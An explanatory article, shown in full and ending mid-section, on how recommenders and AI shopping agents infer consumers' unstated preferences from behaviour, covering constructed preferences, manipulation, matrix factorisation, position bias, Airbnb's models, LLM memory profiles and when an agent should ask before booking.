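# Inferring consumers' unstated preferences from behaviour: recommendation systems and shopping agents

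## What an unstated preference is

An *unstated preference is* something a person wants, or would want, but has not told the system. For example, a traveller who asks an online booking service only for "a hotel in Lisbon for three nights" has not said what price, neighbourhood or size of hotel they want, how much street noise they can tolerate, or whether they want anything else from the trip. Online shops, streaming services and travel sites try to infer such preferences from what their customers do, and some AI systems also act on what they infer.

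A *recommender* is a system that ranks or suggests items, such as forty Lisbon hotels, and leaves the choice to the person. An *agent* is an AI system that takes actions for a person, such as searching, planning, booking and paying. A wrong guess by a recommender usually means some extra scrolling for the traveller, while an agent with a card number can book a non-refundable room based on the same guess. Many products fall between the two. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, describe ChatGPT Shopping Research, Perplexity Shopping and Amazon's Rufus as "agentic" recommenders, which chat with shoppers about what they want, search for products and write up a shortlist, but leave the choice to the shopper.

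These systems get evidence of preferences in two ways. *Implicit feedback* is behaviour, such as clicks, viewing time, saves and bookings, that a system uses as evidence of preference. *Elicitation* is drawing out a preference by asking questions or showing options. Researchers often classify preferences along similar lines. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents that adapt to individual users, separates explicit preferences, which users specify directly, from implicit ones, which the system has to infer. This distinction describes the system's evidence but leaves out the traveller's state of mind, which determines what it would mean for an inference to be right.

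### Three kinds of unstated preference

The traveller's budget is a preference that is *known but unsaid*. They know they do not want to pay more than €150 a night, but they did not mention it. People leave such things out because they forget, or because the point seems too obvious to type. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), a framework for testing agents on requirements that users expect but never state, gives the example of someone who asks for Do Not Disturb during a medical appointment. Silencing the phone completely follows the instruction but may still be wrong, since the person may want emergency contacts to get through. An inference about a known but unsaid preference is correct if the person would have said the same thing when asked, so an agent can easily check it by asking.

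A dislike of large hotels can be harder to discover. Perhaps the traveller has come home from several big hotels in a bad mood and never worked out why. If the service asks about hotel size, they might well answer that it doesn't matter. But if it shows them a 400-room tower next to a twelve-room guesthouse, they immediately prefer the guesthouse. The traveller *held this preference but had never put it into words*. An inference about such a preference is correct if the person, on seeing it, agrees that it describes them.

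Viappiani, Faltings and Pu (2011), in *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions*, studied a search method in which people build up a description of what they want by criticising the options on the screen. When the researchers added suggestions aimed at preferences users might hold but had not mentioned, users expressed more preferences, which raised their chance of finding the item they most preferred by up to 78%. *DimSteer* (2026) applies the same idea to writing with a language model. A writer may not think to ask for a less deferential message, but may recognise that wish once the tool offers deference as something to adjust.

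The traveller has never taken a food tour and has no view about them, so if asked, they would shrug or guess. This preference is *not yet formed*. When the system makes an inference, there is no existing preference for it to match, so the inference can only be tested later. It is correct if the person endorses the choice after living with it.

Philosophers have a vocabulary for the difference between the large hotel and the food tour. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), a preference is a subjective comparison, in which a person ranks one thing above another, and such rankings can have gaps. Some gaps close in exactly one way once the person reflects or learns more. The dislike of large hotels is like that. Other gaps could close in several ways, with nothing yet to determine which. A traveller who gets a good guide on a dry evening may come home a person who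 likes food tours; the same traveller in the rain, with a bad guide, may not. (There are also gaps that never close, because the person cannot weigh the options on one scale. The entry's example is a choice between losing the pyramids and losing the giant panda. Few hotel bookings are like this.)

In a small study, Saracay and colleagues measured how often people need help before they can say what they want. They used a classification from economics that sorts product features by what a shopper needs to form a preference. Some features, such as price and size, need only a question, while others require examples or an explanation, such as how viscose differs from lyocell. The study asked 25 people to imagine buying a sweater with an AI agent's help. For each of ten features, they could answer a question, ask for examples, or ask for an explanation. Nobody could answer all ten questions without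 first asking for examples or an explanation. Participants stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. What participants needed varied from person to person for every feature except gender, so a designer cannot decide in advance which questions will work.

However, the study counted any non-empty answer as a success, so it cannot distinguish people who recognised a taste in necklines they already had from people who came up with one to fill in a text box. The formal model behind the study also gives each shopper a target item from the start, and a good conversation uncovers that item's features. This fits the traveller who dislikes large hotels, but it fits the food tour poorly because the traveller has no tour in mind.

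### What people say and what they choose

A *stated preference* is what a person says they want, and a *revealed preference* is what an observer infers from their choices that they want. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference in terms of choice, without reference to mental states. On that view, a traveller who books a guesthouse when a tower hotel was also available prefers the guesthouse by definition, and the preference involves no further fact about the traveller's mind.

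Economists have largely not followed Samuelson that far, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but they kept the method of deriving rankings from observed choices. The simplest rule counts X as at least as good as Y if the person has chosen X from a set that also contained Y. It is easy to see how this goes wrong. Choices depend on beliefs, and the traveller may have booked the tower because the photographs made it look small. They also depend on the rest of the menu. The encyclopedia has a dinner guest called Erna who politely declines the last apple in the bowl but would take it if there were an orange as well. A system watching Erna would record that she prefers nothing to an apple, then that she prefers an apple to nothing. (Theorists have also proved that behaviour alone, without assumptions about how people choose, is compatible with many different sets of preferences.)

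What people say they want can also be distorted. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) summarises older research as finding that stated preferences tend to reflect ideals, intentions and socially acceptable answers, while choices are made under constraints and trade-offs. Someone who says they want "somewhere authentic" and then books a chain hotel by the airport has not necessarily lied or made a mistake either time. I would not treat either the statement or the choice as the person's true preference, and the next body of evidence suggests that sometimes there is no single true preference.

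### Preferences that people build while answering

Psychologists call a preference *constructed* when people form it while answering a question or looking at options, instead of retrieving one they already had. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, illustrates the idea with an old joke about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thinks the research on preferences favours the third umpire's view. Wording alone can shape a preference. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) cites the finding that people view a medical treatment more favourably when told its survival rate than when told its mortality rate, though the probabilities are identical.

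The classic demonstration uses gambles. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Lichtenstein and Slovic suspected that people choosing between two bets attend mostly to the chances of winning, while people pricing a bet attend mostly to the size of the prize. If so, for some pairs of bets, a person should choose one but put a higher price on the other. Experiments with students found this pattern. Because students in a laboratory might not care much about the outcome, Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the test on the balcony of the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, with a professional dealer, a roulette wheel and the players' own money (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, 1972).

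Players began by choosing between bets in pairs. One pair set a safe bet (11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips, 1 in 12 of losing 24) against a long shot (2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips, 10 in 12 of losing 5). Both have the same expected value, the average result over many plays:

$$\tfrac{11}{12}(12)-\tfrac{1}{12}(24)=9 \qquad \tfrac{2}{12}(79)-\tfrac{10}{12}(5)=9$$

Later the player saw the bets again, one at a time, and named a price for selling each one to the dealer. A spin of the wheel then set the dealer's offer. If the offer matched or beat the player's price, the dealer bought the bet; otherwise the player played it. Under that rule, players can't gain by naming a price other than what the bet is worth to them.

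Forty-four people completed 53 games. Among the favourable bets, they chose the safe bet 229 times. In 185 of those cases (81%), the same player later put a higher price on the long shot they had turned down. The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot and then pricing the safe bet higher, occurred in 25 of 255 cases (10%). Carelessness would not produce such a lopsided pattern. Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people pricing a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards too little, whereas people choosing between two bets have no such starting point. Players chose small stakes, usually 5 cents a chip and never more than 25.

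A preference that is not yet formed is hard to find, as one student from the earlier laboratory work shows. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's record of the interview, the student chose the safer of two bets all three times, but priced it at 400 points each time and the rejected bet at 500, 650 and 550. Because both sets of answers are consistent, a system given only the choices would infer that the student preferred the safer bet, and a system given only the prices would infer the reverse. More data of the same kind would strengthen each inference without resolving the conflict. Travel sites use both methods, with some asking for a maximum price per night and others showing two hotels side by side. If the traveller has no settled view, the method partly determines the answer.

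Not everyone accepts so strong a reading. People may have an ordering, and naming a price may be a bad way to measure it. Slovic reports later work that traced nearly two-thirds of reversals to people overpricing the long shot, though he warns against assuming that the choice shows the "true" preference. When Lichtenstein and Slovic confronted eleven of the students with the contradiction, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three did so only after seeing how a trader could exploit the inconsistency to drain their points, and two kept all their answers.

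Economists also tried hard to eliminate preference reversals. David Grether and Charles Plott designed a 1979 study to discredit the effect but found it anyway. Other teams eventually eliminated reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. That seems to me the most useful qualification for consumer choice. Someone who flies to Lisbon every month has had plenty of repetition and feedback about hotels, while a first-time visitor considering a food tour has had none. Slovic's account of how preferences are constructed is about choices like the visitor's, which are complex and perhaps unfamiliar.

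### Persuasion and manipulation

If the way a system asks can help form the preference, the system influences people whether or not its designers want it to. *Steering* means moving a person's choice towards an option that someone else wants chosen. An agent can steer by *persuasion*, giving the traveller reasons to weigh, such as that the tour lasts three hours, costs €60 and stops at five places. *Manipulation* is steering that works by being hidden or by bypassing the person's judgement. Examples include ranking a sponsored tour first and labelling it "matched to your tastes", or falsely warning that only two places remain.

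Philosophers have not settled on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most proposals by whether they define it as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure. One influential proposal, from Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, equates it with hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This fits a sponsored ranking well but excludes nagging and guilt trips, which people notice. Counting every non-rational influence as manipulation is too broad, since it would make a graphic warning about texting while driving manipulative.

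Defenders of nudges, which are deliberate but non-coercive changes to how a choice appears, often point out that some arrangement is unavoidable. For example, some hotel has to come first on the page. The encyclopedia argues that this does not by itself justify influencing people deliberately. Passengers on a crowded underground train cannot help bumping into each other, but that does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the closing doors.

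This matters most for preferences that are not yet formed, because the test is whether the person endorses them afterwards, and endorsement is easy to get. Collins, in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on people who start with no preference, acquire one from the nudge, and end up happy and possibly grateful. The traveller may be sincerely glad of the food tour but would have been just as glad of an evening of fado, so their gladness is poor evidence that the system detected anything. Sugden (2017), in *‘Better off, as judged by themselves’*, complains that Sunstein and Richard Thaler's book *Nudge* switches between two readings of the phrase in his title, and that sticking to either would have made the book less persuasive. A stricter test would be whether the traveller still endorses the tour after learning why the system suggested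 it and who paid for its placement.

No single kind of evidence covers all of this. Theory can show which questions no amount of behavioural data could settle. Tests with *simulated users* (programs or language models that play the customer) have a known right answer because researchers wrote the preferences in, but for the same reason they reveal little about preferences nobody has formed. Real participants can report whether they recognise an inferred preference as their own. Field data show what customers did, but seldom whether they were glad they did it. Experiments in mock shops and on persuasion can isolate what changes a purchase. Simulations show where an incentive leads under stated assumptions. Incidents and court cases establish that a harm has happened, but not how common it is.

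## How systems turn behaviour into an estimate of preference

Even if a hotel site has never asked a traveller about street noise, it has a log of the listings they opened, saved and booked. Companies use such logs to build a *preference profile*, the stored estimate of what one person wants, which can be a row of numbers or a page of text. Engineers have been developing new ways to do this for decades, and the newer methods often reuse older ideas.

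### Weighting the signals

Some actions are stronger evidence of preference than others. Opening a listing takes a second and may mean nothing. Saving it suggests some interest, and paying €400 for the item suggests much more. Hu, Koren and Volinsky expressed this idea as a formula in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (2008). They were building a recommender for a digital television service, which recorded what each set-top box was tuned to but had no ratings from viewers.

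For viewer $u$ and programme $i$, $r_{ui}$ is the amount watched: 0.7 for 70% of a show, 2 for a show watched twice. It is tempting to read this number as a measure of liking. But people may watch a series they quite like every week and their favourite film once. Hu and colleagues therefore split the observation in two. The preference $p_{ui}$ is a yes-or-no guess, 1 if the viewer watched any of the programme and 0 if not. The confidence $c_{ui}$ is how far to trust that guess:

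$$c_{ui} = 1 + \alpha r_{ui}$$

With $\alpha = 40$, which worked well in their experiments, one full viewing gives a confidence of 41 and two give 81, while a programme the viewer never watched gets 1. The leading 1 matters because viewing logs contain no dislikes. Someone who did not watch a programme may have hated the idea of it, never heard of it, or been out that evening. A system that ignored unwatched programmes would have only likes to learn from, so the formula treats each unwatched programme as a very weak "no".

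A travel site can use the same formula by giving each kind of action its own value of $r$. If a click is 0.1, a save 0.5 and a booking 1 (illustrative values), the confidence weights are 5, 21 and 41.

Hu and colleagues tested the idea by training on four weeks of data from about 300,000 boxes and predicting the following week's viewing, leaving out anything a household had already watched. They measured the average position in the ranked list of the shows people went on to watch. The top of the list is 0%, and random guessing would average 50%. Ranking by popularity alone scored 16.5%. A model fitted to the raw viewing amounts scored 13.4%, one fitted to the yes-or-no guesses 10.5%, and one that added the confidence weights 8.6%. Treating behaviour as evidence of varying strength, instead of as a rating, accounts for a large part of the overall improvement.

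The weights do not show who acted or why. Televisions stay on while people sleep, so Hu and colleagues gave less weight to shows that played one after another without a change of channel. The third counted for half and the fifth for about 2%. They had no similar correction for gifts or shared accounts. Except for households with almost no history, heavy viewers were no easier to predict than light ones, and Hu and colleagues suspected this was because several people were sharing the set. The same problem arises when one parent books travel for the whole family on a single account.

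### Borrowing from similar people

A site can use confidence weights to decide how much to rely on a traveller's clicks on a few hotels, but not to estimate their interest in the thousands they never saw. *Collaborative filtering* estimates that interest from other customers' behaviour. In its simplest form, the system finds people who liked the same things and recommends what else they liked.

A more accurate form is *matrix factorisation*, which Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, describe from their experience in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. The system gives each user a list of numbers, $x_u$, and each item a list of the same length, $y_i$. Its prediction is their dot product, which multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results:

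$$\hat p_{ui} = x_u^{\top} y_i = \sum_k x_{uk}\, y_{ik}$$

Suppose there are two entries, one for quiet and one for a central location, and the traveller's list is (0.9, 0.2). A back-street guesthouse at (0.8, 0.3) scores 0.72 + 0.06 = 0.78. A hotel on the main square at (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.09 + 0.18 = 0.27, so the guesthouse ranks higher. In a real system there may be 20 to 200 entries, and nobody decides what they stand for. An algorithm searches for the numbers that best reproduce the recorded behaviour. In the version with confidence weights, it minimises

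$$\sum_{u,i} c_{ui}\left(p_{ui} - x_u^{\top} y_i\right)^2 + \lambda\left(\sum_u \lVert x_u\rVert^2 + \sum_i \lVert y_i\rVert^2\right)$$

The first part penalises each wrong prediction in proportion to the confidence behind it. The second keeps the numbers small, so that the model does not fit chance patterns in the data. The sum covers every pairing of a user with an item, which can mean billions of terms. A shortcut is to hold the item lists fixed and calculate each user's best list exactly, then hold the user lists fixed and do the same for the items. The algorithm alternates between these two steps, typically for about ten rounds.

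This method can pick up preferences that people have never put into words. Koren and colleagues examined the Netflix factors and found that one ran from lowbrow comedies and horror to serious films with strong female leads, and another from quirky independent films to mainstream formula, though no viewer had described their taste that way. A traveller who has never realised they dislike large hotels can benefit from a factor that happens to track hotel size, provided that other people with similar clicks also avoid large hotels.

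But the traveller can't easily check such a profile. Hu and colleagues found a way to trace a recommendation back to the past viewing that contributed most to it, and the explanations looked sensible. For example, *Spider-Man* was recommended because the household had watched superhero cartoons. But in their three examples, the top five shows accounted for only 35% to 40% of the recommendation, and the rest was spread thinly over everything else the household had watched.

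Much of what looks like a person's taste for an item reflects how harshly they rate in general and how well liked the item is. Koren and colleagues give the example of Joe, a harsh critic, rating *Titanic*. If the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets 0.5 more than average and Joe gives 0.3 less, the best first guess is 3.9, before accounting for whether he likes romances or ships. Only the difference between 3.9 and his actual rating is evidence of a match between Joe and the film. Similarly, a click on a cheap, well-photographed hotel that everybody clicks is weak evidence of what one person prefers.

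Collaborative filtering has no data on a new customer or a new hotel, which is known as the *cold start* problem. Tastes also change over time, so Koren and colleagues let the user's numbers vary, for instance when a fan of psychological thrillers moves on to crime dramas. They point out that ratings may also change because a different member of the household is now doing the rating, or because a film has had a big advertising campaign.

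### Correcting for what was on the screen

A click is a choice among the things a site showed, in the order it showed them. Someone who didn't click a guesthouse on page nine of the results probably never saw it. Hu and colleagues gave every unwatched programme the same low confidence to save computing time, but acknowledged that a careful analysis would separate shows the viewer had passed over from those on obscure channels or those that aired at the same time as a favourite. *Embedding-Based Retrieval for Airbnb Search* describes a stricter rule for training the system that picks candidate homes. For each trip, the home the guest booked is the positive example, and only homes that appeared in the guest's results but weren't booked count as negatives.

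Position is harder to deal with, because it distorts the clicks themselves. Suppose a traveller to Lisbon wants either quiet or the city centre, and the site starts with even odds. On three occasions it shows one quiet hotel and one central hotel. Travellers who want quiet click the quiet hotel 80% of the time; those who want the centre click it 30% of the time. This traveller clicks the quiet hotel all three times. By Bayes' rule, which weighs each explanation by how well it predicts what happened, the probability that they want quiet is

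$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8^3}{0.5 \times 0.8^3 + 0.5 \times 0.3^3} = \frac{0.512}{0.512 + 0.027} \approx 95\%$$

Now suppose that the quiet hotel was always listed first, and that half of all clicks simply go to whatever is on top. A quiet-seeker then clicks it with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 90%, and a centre-seeker with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 65%. The same three clicks now give

$$\frac{0.9^3}{0.9^3 + 0.65^3} = \frac{0.729}{0.729 + 0.275} \approx 73\%$$

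A single click on the quiet hotel, with no help from its position, would also have given 73%, so two of the three clicks in effect added nothing. It would take seven clicks in the top slot to bring the estimate above 90%. A click on the second result keeps its full weight as evidence, though, because nobody clicks the second result out of habit. If the traveller had passed over the quiet hotel and clicked the central one below it, that would have been as strong a sign of wanting the centre as it would be without position effects.

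Both calculations also treat the three clicks as independent. If the traveller was reopening the same page to check the price, the three clicks should count as one, and the estimate that includes the position effect falls to 58%.

To correct for position, a site needs to estimate how many clicks the top slot attracts simply by being first. It can do this by shuffling the results for a small share of searches and comparing how many clicks each position gets. A common correction then gives more weight to clicks on results that people seldom look at. If people look at the tenth result a fifth as often as the first, a click on the tenth counts five times as much. The correction is only as accurate as the estimate, and the effect of position may differ between phones and laptops, or between people in a hurry and people browsing at leisure.

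### Reading actions in order, and why travel is hard

Basic matrix factorisation does not use the order of items in a consumer's history. A *sequence model* uses both order and timing, so five large hotels followed by three guesthouses can lead to a different estimate of preference than the same stays in reverse order.

Travel companies have particular reason to want this because their customers buy so rarely. A music service may log hundreds of plays a month from one listener, whereas a hotel site might log two bookings a year from one customer, one for a trip with a partner and one for a trip with colleagues, with different requirements for each. In a 2018 paper on the personalisation methods they had built at Airbnb, Grbovic and Cheng noted that users rarely consume the same item twice and that a listing can take only one guest for a given set of dates. Travel sites therefore mostly lack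 the repetition that raised the confidence weight for television.

Their method treated a series of clicks the way language software treats a sentence. Each listing gets an *embedding*, a list of numbers arranged so that listings clicked alongside similar listings get similar numbers. According to Airbnb's account, quoted by Best Practice AI, a catalogue of company AI projects, the model learned 32 numbers for each of 4.5 million listings from more than 800 million click sessions. A new session started after any pause of more than 30 minutes. *Real-time Personalization using Embeddings for Search Ranking*, a set of notes on the method, describes how a window slides along each session and the model learns to associate each listing with its neighbours. The listing the guest booked counts as a neighbour throughout, however many clicks away it was, so its numbers become more similar to those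 of the listings clicked earlier.

The embeddings captured preferences that guests often leave unstated, such as for a place's feel and decor, or for houseboats, treehouses and castles. In a live test, a carousel that used the embeddings to show similar listings had a 21% higher click-through rate, and 4.9% more guests came across the listing they eventually booked in the carousel. Some of those guests would have found the same listing by scrolling, so the second figure reflects convenience. Neither figure measures whether guests had better stays.

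Later Airbnb models used more of the guest's journey. Liu, He and colleagues (2023) added intermediate actions as positive and negative milestones, since guests often spend weeks comparing places and hosts can still reject or cancel a request. *JourneyFormer* (Zha, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaced hundreds of hand-built statistics, such as a guest's average booking price, with a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. It takes in up to 80 rare events (bookings, cancellations, reviews, complaints) from the past seven years and up to 200 listing views from the past 21 days. The split is necessary because views make up 97.8% of all events and would otherwise crowd out the bookings.

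In a three-week live test against Airbnb's previous model, JourneyFormer raised the number of guests with an uncancelled booking by 0.55% and the number of uncancelled nights by 0.82%. Airbnb considers a 0.3% gain significant for a ranking that engineers have tuned for many years. The previous model already used about 900 features, including summaries of each guest's history, so these figures measure the gain from interpreting behaviour better rather than the total value of personalisation.

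The failed experiments also show the limits of using clicks to infer preference. Prediction improved steadily as guests accumulated bookings and reviews, but it peaked at 11 to 20 recent views and then declined. Zha and colleagues suspect that people who open many listings are often browsing without a firm plan. Training the model to predict views as well as bookings improved its scores on past data but brought no gain in live tests. Updating profiles in real time instead of daily produced a larger offline gain, of more than 5%, but live bookings didn't increase because the ranker had learned to show guests the listings they had already opened. Guests tend to book something they have viewed, so this predicts bookings well, but it doesn't help them because they already know the listing exists.

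In *Personalizing Airbnb search by learning from the guest journey*, Zha, Tan and colleagues report a further 0.28% gain in uncancelled bookings from a ranker that compares candidate listings with one another instead of scoring each alone. The result fits how people usually choose hotels, by comparing the options on the page.

Another Airbnb model is for travellers who don't yet know where they want to go. *Recommending Travel Destinations to Help Users Explore*, by Guo, Xu and colleagues, describes these travellers' preferences as still forming. The model treats each action as a token, like a word in a text, and predicts a city and region. Each booking yields 14 training examples. Seven come from the week before the booking and include searches and views. The other seven come from random dates 8 to 365 days before it and include only earlier bookings, to imitate someone who hasn't started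 looking.

Bookings rose significantly in live tests in regions where English is not the main language. However, the training set-up labels a traveller in January with the city they booked in August, which assumes they already wanted to go there in January. Some travellers did, but others may have chosen the city because of a friend's photographs in May or because Airbnb suggested it. The model's accuracy would not distinguish between these cases.

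### Profiles written by language models

A system built on a language model can store a consumer's profile as text. It typically saves past conversations or notes about them, retrieves what seems relevant to a new request, and adds it to the prompt along with the request. A traveller's profile might include "asked for a courtyard room twice; complained about a bar downstairs in Porto", which the traveller could read and correct, unlike a row of numerical factors.

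Retrieval is itself a recommendation problem, because the space for retrieved text is limited. *Agent Memory as Recommendation* (2026) treats the request as the user, stored remarks as the items, and the available space as the page of results. In its example, the evidence for a request is in two of 50 past sessions. A selector that made no language-model calls did at least as well as a method that made 64 per question, and it cost about a third as much to run.

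Systems also need to record when a preference no longer holds. *HabitusMem* (2026) stores preferences as beliefs, each with a status. When a user retracts a preference, the system keeps the record but marks it as retracted, so the agent can recognise the old preference in new wording and avoid acting on it. In a shopping example, the user's request included none of the details needed for the purchase. The agent got the brand, flavour, size and address from the stored beliefs, along with an alternative from the user's history when the item was out of stock, and completed the order without asking again.

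Agents can also use a form of collaborative filtering. In one set-up in *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), an agent can see other users' preferences, but its instructions let it use them only as weak hints, and the current user's own preferences take priority when the two conflict.

A model may store a preference and still not act on it. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that learns of a user's peanut allergy from an email it was asked to polish, and later recommends pad thai with crushed peanuts. Adding a memory system to GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, raised the rate at which it used stored preferences from 16.3% to 54.6%.

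Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Profiling to Synthesis*, call this the knowledge-to-action gap. In their example, someone who loves spicy food has just had a wisdom tooth out and asks an agent to order dinner. Current agents typically order something spicy, even though they can recall the extraction when asked about it. To measure the gap, they built a test of 6,962 tasks with simulated users, whose histories contain a relevant exchange only about once in 100 turns. The score is the share of a user's unstated requirements that the finished work meets.

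Their own system, IBA-Agent, works in stages:

1. It turns the request into five kinds of search through the history: for style, structure, trade-offs (such as cost against quality), past corrections, and habits.
2. It removes duplicates, scores each passage from 0 to 10 for how clearly it reveals a preference, and drops anything below 5. Explicit feedback gets more weight than behavioural hints, much as a booking outweighs a click.
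3. It extracts the preferences that bear on the task and writes a plan for applying them, such as a constraint on price or an order of priorities.
4. It carries out the task according to the plan, either as text or as the details of an order or booking.

With the same underlying model, DeepSeek-V3.2, ordinary retrieval scored 66.9, IBA-Agent scored 78.8, and a version that let the model call the stages as tools scored 81.9. Much of the gain came from the searching, since the score fell to 70.5 without it. Removing the extraction and planning stage lowered the score by only 2.5 points. Scores rose when a task had two relevant pieces of history instead of one, but often fell when it had three. Every model was better at answering questions about a user's preferences than at acting on them. In one case, neither IBA-Agent nor the plain model changed a diet plan from three meals a day to four,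 although the user's history included the update.

GPT-5.1 generated all of these histories, and other language models marked the results. The scores therefore depend on how one model simulates the effect of preferences on behaviour, and its simulated users may be more consistent than real people. For example, a simulated user who prefers concise reports will shorten every long draft, which a real person might not do.

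### When a profile helps and when it gets in the way

In *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences*, Gan, Tang and Liu (2026) measured what a stored profile adds as requests become more informative. Each simulated user had habitual favourites among sets of six similar tools, such as six services for ordering coffee. An agent had to pick the right tool and learned from feedback over 500 rounds. At first, nine in ten requests gave no clue to the right tool, and the rest named a tool. Gan and colleagues then replaced a growing share of the vague requests with ones that described the right tool without naming it.

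| Vague requests replaced by informative ones | No memory | Full record of past choices in the prompt | Separate counter makes the default choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | 32.6% | 45.6% |
| One third | 48.6% | 47.9% | 50.8% |
| Two thirds | 70.4% | 60.4% | 55.6% |
| All | 93.4% | 74.4% | 62.5% |

The profile raised accuracy by nine points when requests were vague but cut it by 19 when they gave enough detail. The users chose among their favourites partly at random, so no agent could have scored 100% on the vague requests. As an example of a detailed request, a traveller whose ten past bookings were all for quiet places might ask for "somewhere in the thick of the nightlife, for my brother's stag weekend". The request gives the agent the information it needs, and the booking history can only mislead it.

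The last column shows a different design, in which a small program on the user's device tracks which tools have worked for that person and chooses one, adding a bonus for options it has seldom tried. The language model only checks whether the request names a tool. This design did best when requests were vague, because language models followed statistics poorly. Given the same estimates in the prompt, the model departed from the estimated favourite on 61% to 87% of vague requests, depending on the wording, even though choosing the favourite was about three times as accurate. Firmer instructions helped only a little.

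When Gan and colleagues replaced every user's preferences halfway through, the program's accuracy dropped only from 45.6% to 41.6%. A version that merely counted past successes fell from 42.2% to 29.6%, because its counts still reflected the old preferences. Wrong feedback did more harm than missing feedback. Flipping a fifth of the signals cut the program's accuracy to 37.4%, while withholding half of them cut it to 42.8%.

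Two versions of a written persona scored 23.5% and 23.1%, no better than the 23.7% scored with no memory. A difference in tasks may explain why IBA-Agent showed gains and these personas did not. Gan and colleagues tested habits, such as picking one coffee service seven times out of ten, and a sentence like "prefers independent cafés" loses the proportions. Many of IBA-Agent's tasks depend on tone, format or circumstances, which prose records well. A travel agent probably needs both kinds of record, such as a count of how often someone pays extra for breakfast and a note that they travel with a wheelchair.

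Other researchers have examined when an assistant should not use a stored profile. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) sorts stored facts by their relevance to the request. A taste for Sichuan food is irrelevant to a question about the weather and may be worth considering for a food order, whereas vegetarianism should determine what is ordered. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) tests for *over-personalisation*, in which an assistant remembers correctly but repeatedly brings up the same preference or mentions something private in the wrong setting. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* instructs the agent to list the details the task requires, mark those the request already specifies, and search the stored preferences only for the others.

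### Asking or acting

If the request and the profile together still leave doubt, an agent can ask the user. In the earlier example of the traveller in Lisbon, suppose that booking the wrong hotel means a loss of 100, in money and annoyance, while a question means a loss of 10, in time and patience. If the agent estimates a probability $p$ that its preferred option is right, booking without asking has an expected loss of $(1-p) \times 100$. It should book when that is below 10, which means when $p$ is above 90%.

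At 95%, the expected loss from booking is 5, so the agent should book. At 73%, the expected loss is 27, so the agent should ask. The clicks are the same in both cases. An agent that ignored the quiet hotel's position would be confident enough to book, but would be wrong more than a quarter of the time.

The more harm a mistake would do, the more confident an agent should be before it books without asking. If free cancellation reduces the loss from a mistake to 20, the agent should book whenever it is more than 50% confident. If a mistake would ruin a honeymoon, a loss of 1,000, then 95% confidence is not enough. A recommender's mistakes do little harm, so it rarely needs to ask.

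The site can also test its estimate by changing the order of the hotels, which is easier than asking a question. If it lists the central hotel first and the traveller still clicks the quiet one below it, the estimate rises from 73% to 88%. Another such click would raise it above the threshold.

All this assumes that answers to questions are reliable. If they are right only 80% of the time, asking has an expected loss of 30 (10 for the question and 20 for the remaining mistakes), compared with 27 for booking without asking at 73% confidence. Saracay and colleagues give some reason to doubt that asking works reliably. When they gave AI shopping agents a simulated shopper's full preferences at the start, all the models scored highly. None scored as well when it had to learn the preferences through conversation, even when the shopper knew every answer and the agent only had to ask.

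The calculation also assumed that the traveller already wants either quiet or the centre. If they have no settled preference, the agent gives up 10 for an answer that the question may have helped to create.

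## What theory says behaviour cannot reveal

The calculation that gave a 95% probability that the Lisbon traveller wanted quiet relied on a figure for how often people who want quiet click a quiet hotel. A click log cannot supply that figure, because it records what people clicked, not what they wanted. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2023) describes this as an *inversion problem*, in which a mental state, such as a preference, has to be worked out backwards from data that record only behaviour. A submarine commander also works backwards when using sonar. Sonar measures how long sound takes to return, and those times can be converted into distances only because physicists know how fast sound travels in water of a given temperature, pressure and salinity. To infer preferences from clicks and purchases in the same way, psychology would have to explain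 how preferences produce behaviour.

Their example is an imaginary "smart" pantry that tracks what its owner eats and restocks the kitchen. Its maker profits only if customers like it in the long run. The pantry reliably restocks milk, but the owner can't resist Doritos and used to cope by buying only a few small bags. Those bags empty quickly, so the pantry orders larger ones. Its predictions are accurate because the owner eats whatever arrives. More data would improve the predictions but would not show whether the owner is glad to have the larger bags.

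*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) gives a reason to expect such errors. Quick, emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered judgements because they are more frequent and vary less from person to person. A system trained to predict behaviour will therefore tend to model people's reactions better than their judgements.

### Two selves and one session length

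Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, turned the idea into a small mathematical model of a person using a media feed. An impulsive self and a reflective self share control, and the reflective self's preferences count as the person's real ones. The platform sincerely wants to make the person better off, but it can observe only how many items they consume in a session. Four quantities describe what happens:

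- $v$ is the average value of an item to the reflective self, for as long as that self is interested.
- $W$ is the value of what the person could do elsewhere in the same time.
- $q$ is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- $p$ is the probability that an item grips the impulsive self, so that the person goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call this *moreishness*, as with a snack that is hard to put down.

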